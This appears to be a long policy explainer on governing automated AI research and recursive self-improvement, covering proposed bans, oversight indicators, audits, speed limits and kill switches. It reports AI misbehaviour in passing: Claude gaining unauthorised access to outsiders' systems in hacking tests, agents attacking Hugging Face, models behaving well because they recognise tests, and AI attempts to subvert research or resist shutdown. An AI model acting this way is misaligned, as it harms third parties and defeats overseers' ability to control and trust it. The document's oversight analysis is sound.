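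The rule on deception is even broader. Developers train models on human writing, so almost any capable chatbot could write a convincing lie if asked. The write-ups that exaggerated results in Epoch AI's test may have misled readers unintentionally. Unless the final text set a minimum level of skill or harm, the ban could cover nearly every current model, including those scientists use to translate papers.

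Both problems come from banning an ability instead of an activity. An activity is easier to define, since a regulator can ask whether a company gave an agent control of a training run. But a company that already has a capable system can start a forbidden activity in an afternoon, and an inspector might learn about it months later. Banning the ability would prevent this, but it would also take the system away from everyone who uses it for something else.

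The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, objects to any ban based on predictions. ITIF (2026) says that the benefits of advanced AI are already tangible, while many of the most serious risks "remain speculative". The risks of superintelligence are speculative, since it doesn't exist. But governments often restrict things before they cause harm, for example by refusing to approve an unsafe bridge design. Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand, but no one can yet do a similar calculation for an AI system, so regulators would be deciding with much less knowledge.

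### What a ban would do to medicine

ITIF also argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and that a ban would mean giving these up. Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about AI's potential for medicine.

His reply is fairly convincing about the pause, because many scientific models are much smaller than chatbots. The protein model AlphaFold 2 took far less than 10^25 operations to train, so biologists could keep using and improving systems like it. Newport similarly argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic could leave room for progress on many of the most impressive AI systems, including those that study proteins and drive cars, because they have little to do with large language models.

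The separation between general-purpose and specialised models was clearer a few years ago. OpenAI's latest general-purpose model has since beaten a specialised one on a computer-scored test of protein design, so a pause on large models could delay some medical research even if it exempted every specialised tool.

The ban on precursor traits is a bigger problem for Casar's reply. A pause on development lets a hospital keep the tools it has, but a ban on possession might not. If a hospital's diagnostic system used a general-purpose model that could also automate AI research, the model might be illegal however the hospital used it. Sanders and Casar say their new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Removing the ability to do AI research without damaging the rest of the model could be difficult, because much of that research is ordinary programming and data analysis,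 which medical researchers also need.

An exemption for medicine would help only if it covered the model as well as the research. A company could then keep a powerful model for drug discovery, but someone would have to make sure that its engineers didn't also use the model to build a better one.

### Pausing alone, and the alternatives

Critics of a domestic ban also worry that it would help other countries. ITIF says that China won't stop developing advanced AI if the United States does, and that a pause would give China a strategic advantage. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, and Khanna's summary also calls for them and for targeted export controls. But both American bans could begin before any other country agrees to one, so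 their supporters have to accept some loss of America's lead or show that other countries would follow.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, shares many of the sponsors' fears but did not endorse their bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but called for "a more measured approach". He did not specify in his statement in Roll Call which parts of the bill went too far. Three weeks earlier, he had argued in an op-ed for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to end the competition between the two countries. He may therefore be more opposed to the United States acting alone than to a halt in general, though he did not say so.

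ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) recommends monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems rather than prohibiting AI systems. These measures would interfere much less with medicine and other research than a ban would. Incident monitoring works best when people can repair the damage and learn from it, as they can after most software failures. It would work less well if a faulty research system passed its faults to a successor before anyone reported the incident. Audits could catch such a problem earlier, but only if auditors could see how a company used AI in its own research and had the power to stop that use.

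## How could automated research be allowed under supervision?

A government could let companies automate AI research if they report how they do it, admit inspectors, show that their staff understand the results, or stay below a set pace. Outside reviewers already work inside Anthropic by invitation, but nobody has tried testing whether staff understand the results or limiting the pace. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report suggest that outsiders can find weaknesses the public would miss. They also show that reviewers may have to rely on evidence they can't publish.

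The lightest form of supervision is advice. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute argues that AI has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, during a model's development. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the institute's guidance as addressing gaps in how companies train and evaluate models. The institute wants to develop new practices with the companies. These practices could later inform formal technical standards, but the institute isn't trying to make them compulsory.

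The AI Security Institute explains in its November primer that this is urgent because the more of the research AI does, the more each generation of AI shapes the next, and progress could become too fast for people to measure what models can do and test safety measures. Voluntary advice is quick to update when the technology changes, but a company that fears falling behind can ignore it.

### Fourteen things a company could report

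*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far a company has automated its research, how fast its AI is improving, and whether people can still supervise the work. For supervision, it mainly proposes tracking the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap, because it frees researchers to check results and AI agents leave detailed logs. It could also widen the gap by producing more work to check and making each decision more consequential.

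| Indicator | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Most tests cover software engineering, and answers can leak into training data |
| Scores of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the results | The gap depends on how skilled the people are |
| Share of deliberate sabotage that oversight catches in a trial | Whether the company could catch a misbehaving system | A system that follows orders to misbehave may act differently from one that does so unprompted |
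| Tests for deception, sabotage and cheating | How much oversight the models need | Models increasingly recognise tests |
| Fall in the compute needed for a given score | The pace of progress | AI may not be the cause |
| Staff surveys | Which teams AI helps most | People misjudge their own speed and stop counting tasks they have handed over |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences training runs and deployment | Staff may understate it |
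| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to checking it | Hours don't measure attention |
| Defects in AI-made work | How much gets past reviewers | Some defects surface years later |
| AI's attempts to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | Undetected attempts don't count |
| Number and performance of researchers | How many people could supervise | Companies may hire more people as automation grows |
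| How the company divides its compute | A shift towards running AI researchers | Companies may classify the same work differently |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | Chip prices and salaries also affect it |
| Actions AI may take without approval | How much freedom agents have | People may approve everything |

A company could do well on one of these measures while its research sped up beyond its control. Suppose AI agents made 100 attempts to subvert research one year and the company caught half of them. If the agents made 400 attempts the next year and the company caught a tenth, the number of caught attempts it reported would fall from 50 to 40. A regulator who also saw the results of the sabotage trials could tell that the company had become much worse at detecting sabotage.

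Staff numbers can be just as misleading. People may become more valuable before full automation, because AI lets each of them do more and the remaining human tasks limit how fast everything else can move. A company could therefore report more researchers every year until shortly before it needed almost none. Hours spent checking code could also stay constant while the amount of code grew eightfold, so each line would get an eighth of the checking time. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues recommend using the indicators together.

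One proposal is for companies to give governments the most sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps combined into totals for the whole industry. Combined totals would protect trade secrets but could hide the company that matters most. If six companies were working at the same pace and one doubled its pace, the total would rise by only about 17%.

The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it looks for them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and, in July 2026, disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, which that search had missed. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other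 case as serious.

### Inspectors inside the company

Outside auditors could check a company's figures against its records. GovAI suggests that governments could also require independent evaluators to test a model before its developer uses it internally. A law that applies only after release would not cover this internal use.

Such tests carry some risk. The Hugging Face attack and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened during evaluations of hacking ability. In Anthropic's case, an evaluation partner had built the tests, and a configuration error left Claude connected to the internet although it had been told it was in a simulation. A law that required more testing would have to hold the testers to high security standards too.

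Test results also go out of date. METR's assessment of AI acceleration at Anthropic took eleven weeks. If AI improved at ten times today's pace, eleven weeks would bring more progress than two years do now.

Permanent inspectors could follow the work as it changed. GovAI compares this option to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that experts understand the theory behind a reactor far better than they understand why an AI model behaves as it does. Nobody can fully specify how a new model should work inside, so inspectors couldn't check it against a design as they can a nuclear plant. Banking rules offer little help here, because the 2026 US guidance on managing the risks of banks' own models excludes generative AI and AI agents.

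Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to working with independent evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has called on governments to make this compulsory. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October. Six people from METR received company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

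These evaluators still depend on the company's goodwill. Even an auditor who takes no payment has a reason to avoid a harsh report if they expect to need access again next year. Bodkin and colleagues think a strong remedy would be compulsory audits by someone the company can't choose.

Auditors are also scarce. At six people per company, auditing the six signatories of the White House accord would take 36 people, as many as the EU's entire model-evaluation unit had in July. A government could afford 36 salaries, but the auditors would need to know as much as the researchers they were checking, and AI companies compete to hire the same people. To make the most of its auditors, a government could follow GovAI's suggestion to reserve the strictest requirements for companies whose systems are best at AI research.

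### What METR could and could not establish

METR has reviewed two sections of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), came out on 20 October. METR wrote it before the new access began. The second review, on automated research, followed on 5 November.

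| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Danger examined | Models acting on goals their developers didn't intend | Automated AI research |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The internal version and extensive other private data |
| Anthropic's control over publication | It could block the review or remove any part, but did neither | It could remove private information, and METR could disclose that it had |
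| METR's conclusion | Catastrophic risk was probably low | Catastrophic risk was low, but the models may have crossed the company's early warning threshold |

In October, METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or its alignment training, which is meant to give models the intended goals. That reason stops applying as the models improve, and two weeks later METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its own assessment that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models get bigger.

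Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may be more common than it believes. The company also included Claude's review of the assessment, but a misaligned model might have reasons to approve of a mistaken assessment.

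METR had private access to examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But the October reviewers worked only from the company's own account, so they couldn't check whether it had left out other problems.

METR had much more evidence for its November work, but the public could see less of the reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and was free to share its main conclusions about risk. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't judge it for themselves.

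Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping its research methods secret, and also a safety reason, because leaked methods could accelerate the whole industry. To limit what becomes public, a regulator could receive the full report while the public received a shorter one. Each extra reader would still make a leak more likely, and auditors who later worked for a rival would take what they had learned with them.

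### Testing whether staff understand the work

Inspectors with full access might still find that nobody at the company can explain its research. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They cite an argument by Lin and colleagues that human oversight becomes empty below a critical level of understanding. A person below that level can still click "approve" but has no real basis for refusing.

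Nobody has measured that level, but some evidence suggests that understanding or attention is falling. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, programmers who used AI to learn unfamiliar software understood it less well and were worse at finding errors. Experts working on familiar projects might lose less.

Bodkin and colleagues also studied code review in public AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor rose by 183%. By June 2026, code with signs of AI use received only 36% as many review comments per thousand lines as code in general had before AI agents were common. Other code received 46% as many. Reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, spread over roughly three times as much code. Comments are only a rough guide to attention, and company researchers may work differently.

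Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", which would work like an oral exam. An auditor would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and study it without telling the team. The team would then get short notice of a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, where they could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

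At least one team member would have to answer adequately about each important aspect of the work. The team would need a deep understanding of the design, how the software behaves, and why they made their main decisions. They would need to know the results well, but in less detail. They wouldn't have to explain why the model itself behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully explain that.

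The team would pass if it showed enough understanding of everything the auditor examined. If it had a gap in a less important area, it would pass on condition that it filled the gap by a deadline. The team would fail if it had a single critical gap or gave a pattern of weak answers on something central. The company would then have to suspend the release, including internal release, of any system that depended on the work until the team fixed the problem. After repeated failures, a whole department could lose its right to release anything, and the company could have to withdraw earlier releases.

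A small number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If a fraction f of projects would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. When a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding one. If only one project in twenty would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Auditors could improve these odds by concentrating on work that people had hardly reviewed.

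The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they missed half, the 99% would drop to about 90%. Teams might also cram for the meeting, which is why they would get so little notice. Auditors would look for evidence that the team had understood the work when approving it, and individuals wouldn't face punishment for a poor result.

A more basic limitation is that a team could pass an audit and still have built something dangerous. They might understand every line of a training program without knowing that the resulting model had learned to deceive them. Bodkin and colleagues describe the audits, which no company has tried yet, as an early warning and a safety brake, and accept that audits alone don't make automated research safe.

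Some researchers would rather have AI do the checking. Bodkin and colleagues mention a start-up, Recursive, that uses automated reviews to catch cheating by its AI systems. If such reviews became reliable, requiring human understanding would slow research for little benefit. But Recursive accepts that safety remains an open research problem, and people would need an independent way to check that the AI reviewers were reliable.

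### Limits on pace

Speed limits are the most restrictive option short of a ban. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, criticises the term "pacing" as vague, since it could cover many different policies. It warns against slowing AI without careful thought, but worries that if AI caused serious disruption, a political backlash could lead to poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. The risk of such a backlash is a reason to design narrower limits in advance.

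GovAI suggests a "speed limit on capabilities growth", meaning a cap on how much AI systems' abilities could increase in a given period. One problem is that this growth is hard to measure. METR's estimates of how much Anthropic had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times its earlier pace, depending on the method. If the law allowed up to 1.5 times, the company could be well within the limit or far above it. Developers also can't be sure how capable a model will be until they have trained it, so the cap would mostly determine whether they could use the model after training.

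Limits on time or compute would be easier to check. Bodkin and colleagues cite a proposal by Lifland and colleagues that would make companies wait before using a new model for AI research and would cap the compute they spend on making AI more capable.

A six-month delay would allow at most two rounds of the feedback loop a year, which by Ord's reasoning would stop progress from accelerating without limit. But agents could keep improving the software around the older models in the meantime. And if the company sold the new model during the delay, its competitors might use it for research before the company could, so the rule would have to cover them too.

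The effect of a compute cap would depend on how much experiments matter. If compute and researchers' labour count equally, as Cotra assumes, halving the compute for experiments would initially slow the discovery of better methods by about 29%. If compute counts for two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the slowdown would be about 37%. Someone would also have to decide which experiments counted towards the cap, since research on controlling AI can also make it more useful.

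Another approach is to let research speed up as long as the company meets certain conditions. GovAI suggests requiring adequate safety measures, such as reliable monitoring of automated research, or consultation with a wider range of people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed checkpoints based on capability. A company that already met the conditions would lose little time, so companies would have a reason to do the safety work early.

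Whether a company passed would then depend on the standard of proof. METR thought that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, so Anthropic would probably have passed if it only had to show low risk. By METR's judgment, it would have failed if it had to confidently rule out misalignment. A strict enough standard could amount to a ban, because there may be no known way to meet it yet.

The narrowest power would be to halt specific research jobs in an emergency, which GovAI suggests governments, AI companies and data-centre operators could prepare to do. An official could then stop one suspicious training run while hospitals continued to use the same company's models. This would work only if someone noticed the problem in time, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The operator would also have to know which jobs to stop, probably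 from the company's own records.

All these powers could be abused. GovAI warns that a badly designed system could let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured. Vague measurements would make this easier, because an official could choose the method that put one company over the limit and another under it. Fixed rules that applied equally to everyone would leave less room for favouritism but would be easier for companies to get round.

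Secrecy would make favouritism harder to detect. If a government paused a company's research because of confidential evidence, neither voters nor rival companies could tell whether the pause was justified. Judges could examine the evidence in private and require the government to treat similar companies alike. But they would need their own technical experts, whom companies and regulators would already be competing to hire.

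## Can a rule limit automated research and leave translation tools alone?

A rule could limit automated AI research and leave translation almost untouched, but only if it restricts what AI developers do with their models rather than which models may exist. One general-purpose model can translate a Japanese clinical paper, rank the ideas in a thousand machine-learning papers, and run experiments to test the best ideas. If a government bans the model to stop the experiments, people can't use it for translation either.

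Judging by what their sponsors have published, none of the main American proposals targets literature tools. In their bill summary, Sanders and Casar give subverting shutdown commands and unauthorised cyberattacks as examples of dangerous capabilities. They don't mention translating, searching or summarising papers, either to restrict or to protect these uses. According to the blog Noahpinion, the biggest question in the debate over slowing AI is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. A law that restricts literature tools would therefore most likely do so by accident, because of how legislators define its scope.

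### Restricting powerful models

A legislator could restrict models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, or models with certain abilities. Sanders and Casar's bill does both. Compute is easier to check, because the developer has records of how much it used and nobody has to predict what the model might do.

Both versions restrict every use of the model, including translation. Scientists could still translate with other software, since Google Translate did about as well as GPT-4o in Kleidermacher and Zou's test. They would find it harder to replace a strong model that compares hundreds of papers.

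A limit on powerful models can also miss automated research that uses weaker ones. A company could run thousands of copies of a smaller model, or improve the software that turns it into an agent.

If the threshold depends on ability, someone also has to decide when a model has reached it. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), Anthropic's policy has since July included a threshold for AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that sharply accelerates development. Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold has been hard to apply, and a regulator would know less about the models than the company does.

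### Restricting certain tasks

A law could instead restrict designing, training and testing AI systems, while leaving translation, search and summarising legal with any model. This is close to the distinction most people have in mind, but research tasks are easy to disguise. A company could ask one agent to tidy some code, another to compare two columns of numbers and a third to suggest a better setting. Each request looks like ordinary office work, and only someone who saw all three would recognise an experiment on an AI model.

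The restriction would also cover plenty of harmless work. A biology student who trains a small model to recognise birdsong is developing AI, and so is a safety researcher who tests a model for deception. A definition as broad as Toner and colleagues' would even cover an AI engineer's use of a literature tool.

To enforce the rule everywhere, someone would have to monitor what people ask their AI tools to do. A chemist with unpublished results or a hospital with patient records would have good reason to object. People who only wanted a translation would keep the tool but lose some privacy.

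### Restricting AI that works alone

A rule could also restrict AI only when it works without people. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an AI system making and evaluating changes "to itself or its successor without human involvement". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision separate from an agent's capability. A regulator could therefore require a developer to add human approvals without taking the model away from anyone.

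A company could meet such a requirement with very little supervision. Ginns and colleagues report that OpenAI said its agents' workdays per researcher rose elevenfold over five months this year. If researchers' checking time stayed the same, each day of agent work would get one-eleventh as much attention, but a person could still approve all of it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that any claim about autonomous RSI has to specify how much people are involved, and at which stages. If someone approved a research goal in January and the finished model in June, the agents could still have made every decision in between.

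The rule could also wrongly cover systems that work by themselves but do not improve AI. Examples are a literature tool that searches overnight and the robot scientist Adam, which chose and ran its own experiments on yeast genes.

### Restricting work that improves AI

A law could restrict only work that feeds back into further AI research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats this feedback as the defining feature of recursive improvement, and notes that greater use of AI in research doesn't by itself show that recursive improvement is happening. Such a law would still allow AI agents to search for antibiotics, however independently they worked.

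The law would have to define when an AI system improves itself. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) defines a system as self-improving if experience changes its model, the software that runs the model, or the knowledge it carries from task to task, so that it does later tasks of the same kind better or with fewer resources. Under this definition, a translation tool that remembers a doctor's corrections would count as self-improving. The choice of definition would matter for the Californian moratorium on self-improving AI that KTVU reported.

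A law that covered only new models would leave the doctor's tool alone. But it would not cover a research agent that improved by rewriting its own software, and it could cover a translation company that trained its next model on customers' corrections.

"Recursive" is a stricter term. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* calls improvement recursive when the means of improving also get better. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) similarly distinguishes recursive self-improvement from getting better at a single task and from lasting improvements to a system. The doctor's tool learns more terms but doesn't get better at learning from corrections, so its improvement isn't recursive.

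This distinction would protect literature tools well, but it is hard to enforce in time. An inspector might need to watch several rounds of improvement to confirm that a system was improving recursively, and by then the process the law was meant to prevent would be under way.

It is also hard to predict where a result will be used, because a developer could save a finding from one project for the next.

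### Restricting certain companies

A law that restricts only certain companies leaves everyone else free to use AI as before. California's proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act would cap compute for recursive self-improvement (RSI) at the five fastest-moving labs, Focal News reports. A chemist who used AI to translate a paper would not have to prove that they used it only for translation. The bill would also require independent verification of the five labs' monthly safety reports.

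A rule for the five fastest labs would apply even if none of them were dangerous, and it would leave out the sixth, which might be nearly as fast. Pace is also hard to measure, as METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic showed. The rule might also miss customers who used a lab's model for their own AI research.

A rule that restricted all AI use at these companies would be needlessly strict, because their staff also use AI to translate and read papers. The California bill avoids this by limiting only the compute for RSI. Reading papers uses very little of a large developer's computing capacity. Five hundred papers of about 10,000 tokens each contain 5 million tokens in total. GovAI estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate two million times as many every day.

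The table applies the five kinds of rule to five cases, assuming that each case involves a frontier model.

| Case | Powerful models | Certain tasks | AI that works alone | Work that improves AI | Certain companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a Japanese clinical paper | Restricted | Free | Free | Free | Free at a hospital |
| Summarising 500 machine-learning papers | Restricted | Free, unless the definition is very broad | Restricted if nobody supervises | Depends on who uses the summary | Restricted only at a covered company |
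| Turning a paper into working code | Restricted | Restricted if the code is for AI | Free if a person reviews the code | Depends on who uses the code | Restricted only at a covered company |
| Agents running experiments that a person chose | Restricted | Restricted if the experiments are on AI | Probably free | Restricted if the results go into a new model | Restricted only at a covered company |
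| Agents training a successor | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted if no person has to approve the work | Restricted | Restricted only at a covered company |

A rule on powerful models treats the first and last cases the same. The other rules don't restrict the translation, and they differ mainly in how they treat the three middle cases.

### Attempts at a finer line

Jackson, of the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Rules based on configuration could presumably treat the same model differently in different settings. For example, heavy duties could apply when the model has permission to start training runs, but not when it is used in a translation app.

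Such a rule still has to specify when it applies. The Institute for Security and Technology, which has an $875,000 grant for its work on recursive self-improvement, says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to identify thresholds for action and work out what should happen when a system crosses one.

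Some members of Congress want the government to track these capabilities as they develop. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would give that job to NIST, the federal standards institute, according to the Office of Congressman Whitesides. The bill is a response to a statement, signed in July by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, that asked for tools to pace automated AI development. Tracking alone would not affect translation tools.

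Chinese writers have published two more detailed scales. *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself"), a July 2026 column in the Chinese newspaper *Economic Observer*, proposes five tiers with a rule for each. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September paper by 35 Chinese researchers, proposes five levels of RSI, according to The Rundown AI. The numbers in the two schemes do not correspond.

| | *Economic Observer* tier | Rule for that tier | Researchers' level |
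|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary research assistance | No extra limits | AI carries out upgrades that people designed |
| 2 | Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation, with logs | AI finds its weak spots and decides how to fix them |
| 3 | AI forms its own hypotheses and changes its structure | Limits on resources and permissions, and outside testing | AI decides what the model learns next |
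| 4 | AI does most of the research and development | Special licence and continuous audit | AI decides how it adapts after deployment |
| 5 | Full RSI | No unsupervised development, and joint international assessment of every experiment | AI redesigns the improvement process itself |

The *Economic Observer* column objects that OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals start from a model's abilities and the risk of catastrophe but don't break up the feedback loop. It proposes four "gates" to do so. For example, the system that makes a change could not also evaluate it, and people would have to approve every major change before deployment. Translation would be unaffected because it falls in tier 1.

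Very little would fall in tier 5. To count as full RSI, a system has to find its own weaknesses, propose a fix, build a new version, and independently judge whether that version is better and safe. Each new version then has to do the same with less human help. In July, the column found no public case that met this standard. At Anthropic, for example, people still chose the research questions and decided which findings went into the next model. Most of the work that worries people today would fall in tiers 2 to 4, so the boundaries between those tiers would matter more than the ban on tier 5.

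A law that copied Tier 3 carelessly could hinder science by covering systems like Co-Scientist, which forms its own biomedical hypotheses but doesn't build AI. The column is about AI that improves itself, so Tier 3 probably isn't meant to cover such systems, but a law would have to make that clear.

The researchers' levels don't cover translation, because translating a paper doesn't improve an AI system. Of the 491 earlier papers they sorted, 75.4% are at levels 1 and 2, and 5.9% (about 29) are at level 5. Even at level 5, people can set the objectives, protect the tests from interference, and veto a release. A ban on "level 5" could therefore cover supervised academic projects that fall outside the AI Security Institute's stricter definition of RSI. A level 5 project also wouldn't necessarily lead to runaway progress, since nobody has yet achieved sustained gains across successive generations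 of models.

### The five cases in law

None of the American bills would restrict translating a Japanese clinical paper. But a doctor could still lose the tool under Sanders and Casar's bill if the underlying model had one of the banned "precursor" traits. In the EU, nearly all the AI Act's duties would fall on the chatbot's maker rather than the doctor. A university that built a translator only for science might qualify for the Act's research exemption. It is less clear whether the exemption would still apply if doctors used the translator to choose treatments, which isn't research.

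Summarising 500 machine-learning papers is harder to classify, because a student writing a review and a developer looking for untested ideas could ask for the same summary. Khanna's ban on self-improving models would probably not apply to either. The California bill would not regulate the student, but it is unclear whether a covered lab would have to count the compute used for the summary as compute for RSI. In the EU, the developer could argue that the summary was part of research on an unreleased model and that the Act excludes such research, but the chatbot that wrote the summary would still be covered.

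How a rule applies to a program that turns papers into code depends partly on what the code does and where it is used. Code that reproduces the statistics in a clinical trial has nothing to do with improving AI. Code for a new training method is relevant to improving AI, but a person who uses it to train a separate model hasn't made the original AI improve itself. If the program adds the code to its own tools, however, it might count as a system that can modify its own functions, one of Sanders and Casar's precursor traits. The EU's research exemption might cover a program that academics built only to reproduce papers. A company that used a similar program to develop products would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

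Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has already largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running the experiments as people direct. This would be legal under Khanna's ban if RSI is defined strictly. It could be illegal under Sanders and Casar's, because a system that runs most of a company's experiments may "greatly accelerate" AI research even if people choose every experiment.

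The California bill might require a covered lab to count these experiments towards its cap, depending on how the final text defines RSI. The EU Act might exempt experiments on an unreleased model but not the agent running them, depending on how the dispute over in-house use is resolved.

The bills aim most directly at the last case, in which agents train a successor, but they may not fully cover it. Khanna's ban, as Stan describes it, may miss agents that train a different model. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes a temporary ban on "recursive AI", which leaves unclear whether those agents are covered. Ginns and colleagues avoid this problem by including a system's successor in their definition. But their definition also requires that no person be involved, so a company might escape it by having an employee approve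 the finished model.

Sanders and Casar's bill would almost certainly cover these agents, because the ability to automate AI research is itself a banned trait. In the EU, a developer that planned to sell the successor would struggle to present the agents as purely scientific. But work on the successor could still be outside the Act until it reached the market or went into service.

### Starting at the experiment

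These cases suggest combining several tests. A rule could apply only to frontier developers, and only when their agents start or change experiments meant to improve general-purpose AI, including full training runs. Staff could still use any model to translate papers, summarise them or turn them into code, but the rule would apply once an agent ran that code in such an experiment. The amount of human approval could determine which safeguards a company needed, but having an employee routinely approve experiments wouldn't exempt it from the rule.

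An inspector could enforce this rule by checking the developer's compute records and experiment logs, without reading what chemists or doctors ask a chatbot. The developer could still disguise some experiments as ordinary computing, but it would have to hide the compute they used as well as the request.

The rule would let developers use AI to search the literature for new ideas. That loophole is small as long as compute for testing the ideas is scarce. A rule limited to frontier developers would also not cover a small company that found a much cheaper way to build capable AI.

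### If the whole model is switched off

A government could still shut down a model that literature tools depend on. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order companies to slow or shut down models that the government judged too dangerous (Politico, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

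Many literature tools are websites or apps that send each request to another company's model. If that company had to suspend the model, the tool would stop working even though nobody had accused the tool's maker of wrongdoing. A tool already connected to a second model might be back within minutes. Others might need days of testing, especially in languages that few models handle well.

Changing models can also spoil work in progress. Suppose a team is summarising 500 papers for a medical review and loses access to its model after 250. AI systems differ greatly in how often they overstate findings, so the second half of the summaries might make treatments look better or worse than the first half. The team would probably have to start again with the new model.

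Slowing a model would do much less harm to readers. A tool that takes five seconds per paper can process 500 papers in about 42 minutes. At a tenth of the speed it would need about seven hours, so the team could leave it running overnight. A company whose agents do most of its research would lose nine-tenths of its automated labour if the slowdown also covered internal use.

An order could also stop the developer's own research agents and let customers keep using the model. That would be enough if the danger came from what the agents were doing, such as training a successor without supervision. If the model itself were unsafe, for example because it attacked other computers whenever it had internet access, the government might have to suspend it for everyone. Even then, people who had already downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it for both translation and automated research,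 because the developer can't switch off their copies.

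## Could limits hold between rival companies and countries?

A company or country might start recursive self-improvement (RSI) even if it would rather nobody did, because it would lose the benefits and still face the danger if it held back alone. An agreement could help if each side could check on the others. Inspectors could probably learn to detect large secret training runs, but automated research on chips a company already owns would be much harder to detect. As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits such research, and the US president has rejected global controls on AI.

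### Why each side might start

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Two parties can each start recursive self-improvement (RSI) or hold back. A party that starts gets a benefit, but each project causes the same expected damage to both parties. Conitzer sets the benefit at 1, and multiplying all the numbers by four avoids fractions without changing either party's best choice.

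The table shows what happens if the benefit is 4 and each project causes expected damage of 3 to each party.

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | A −2, B −2 | A +1, B −3 |
| A holds back | A −3, B +1 | A 0, B 0 |

If B starts, A loses 3 by holding back but only 2 by starting too. If B holds back, A gains 1 by starting and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better by starting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both start and each loses 2, although each would have lost nothing if both had held back. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

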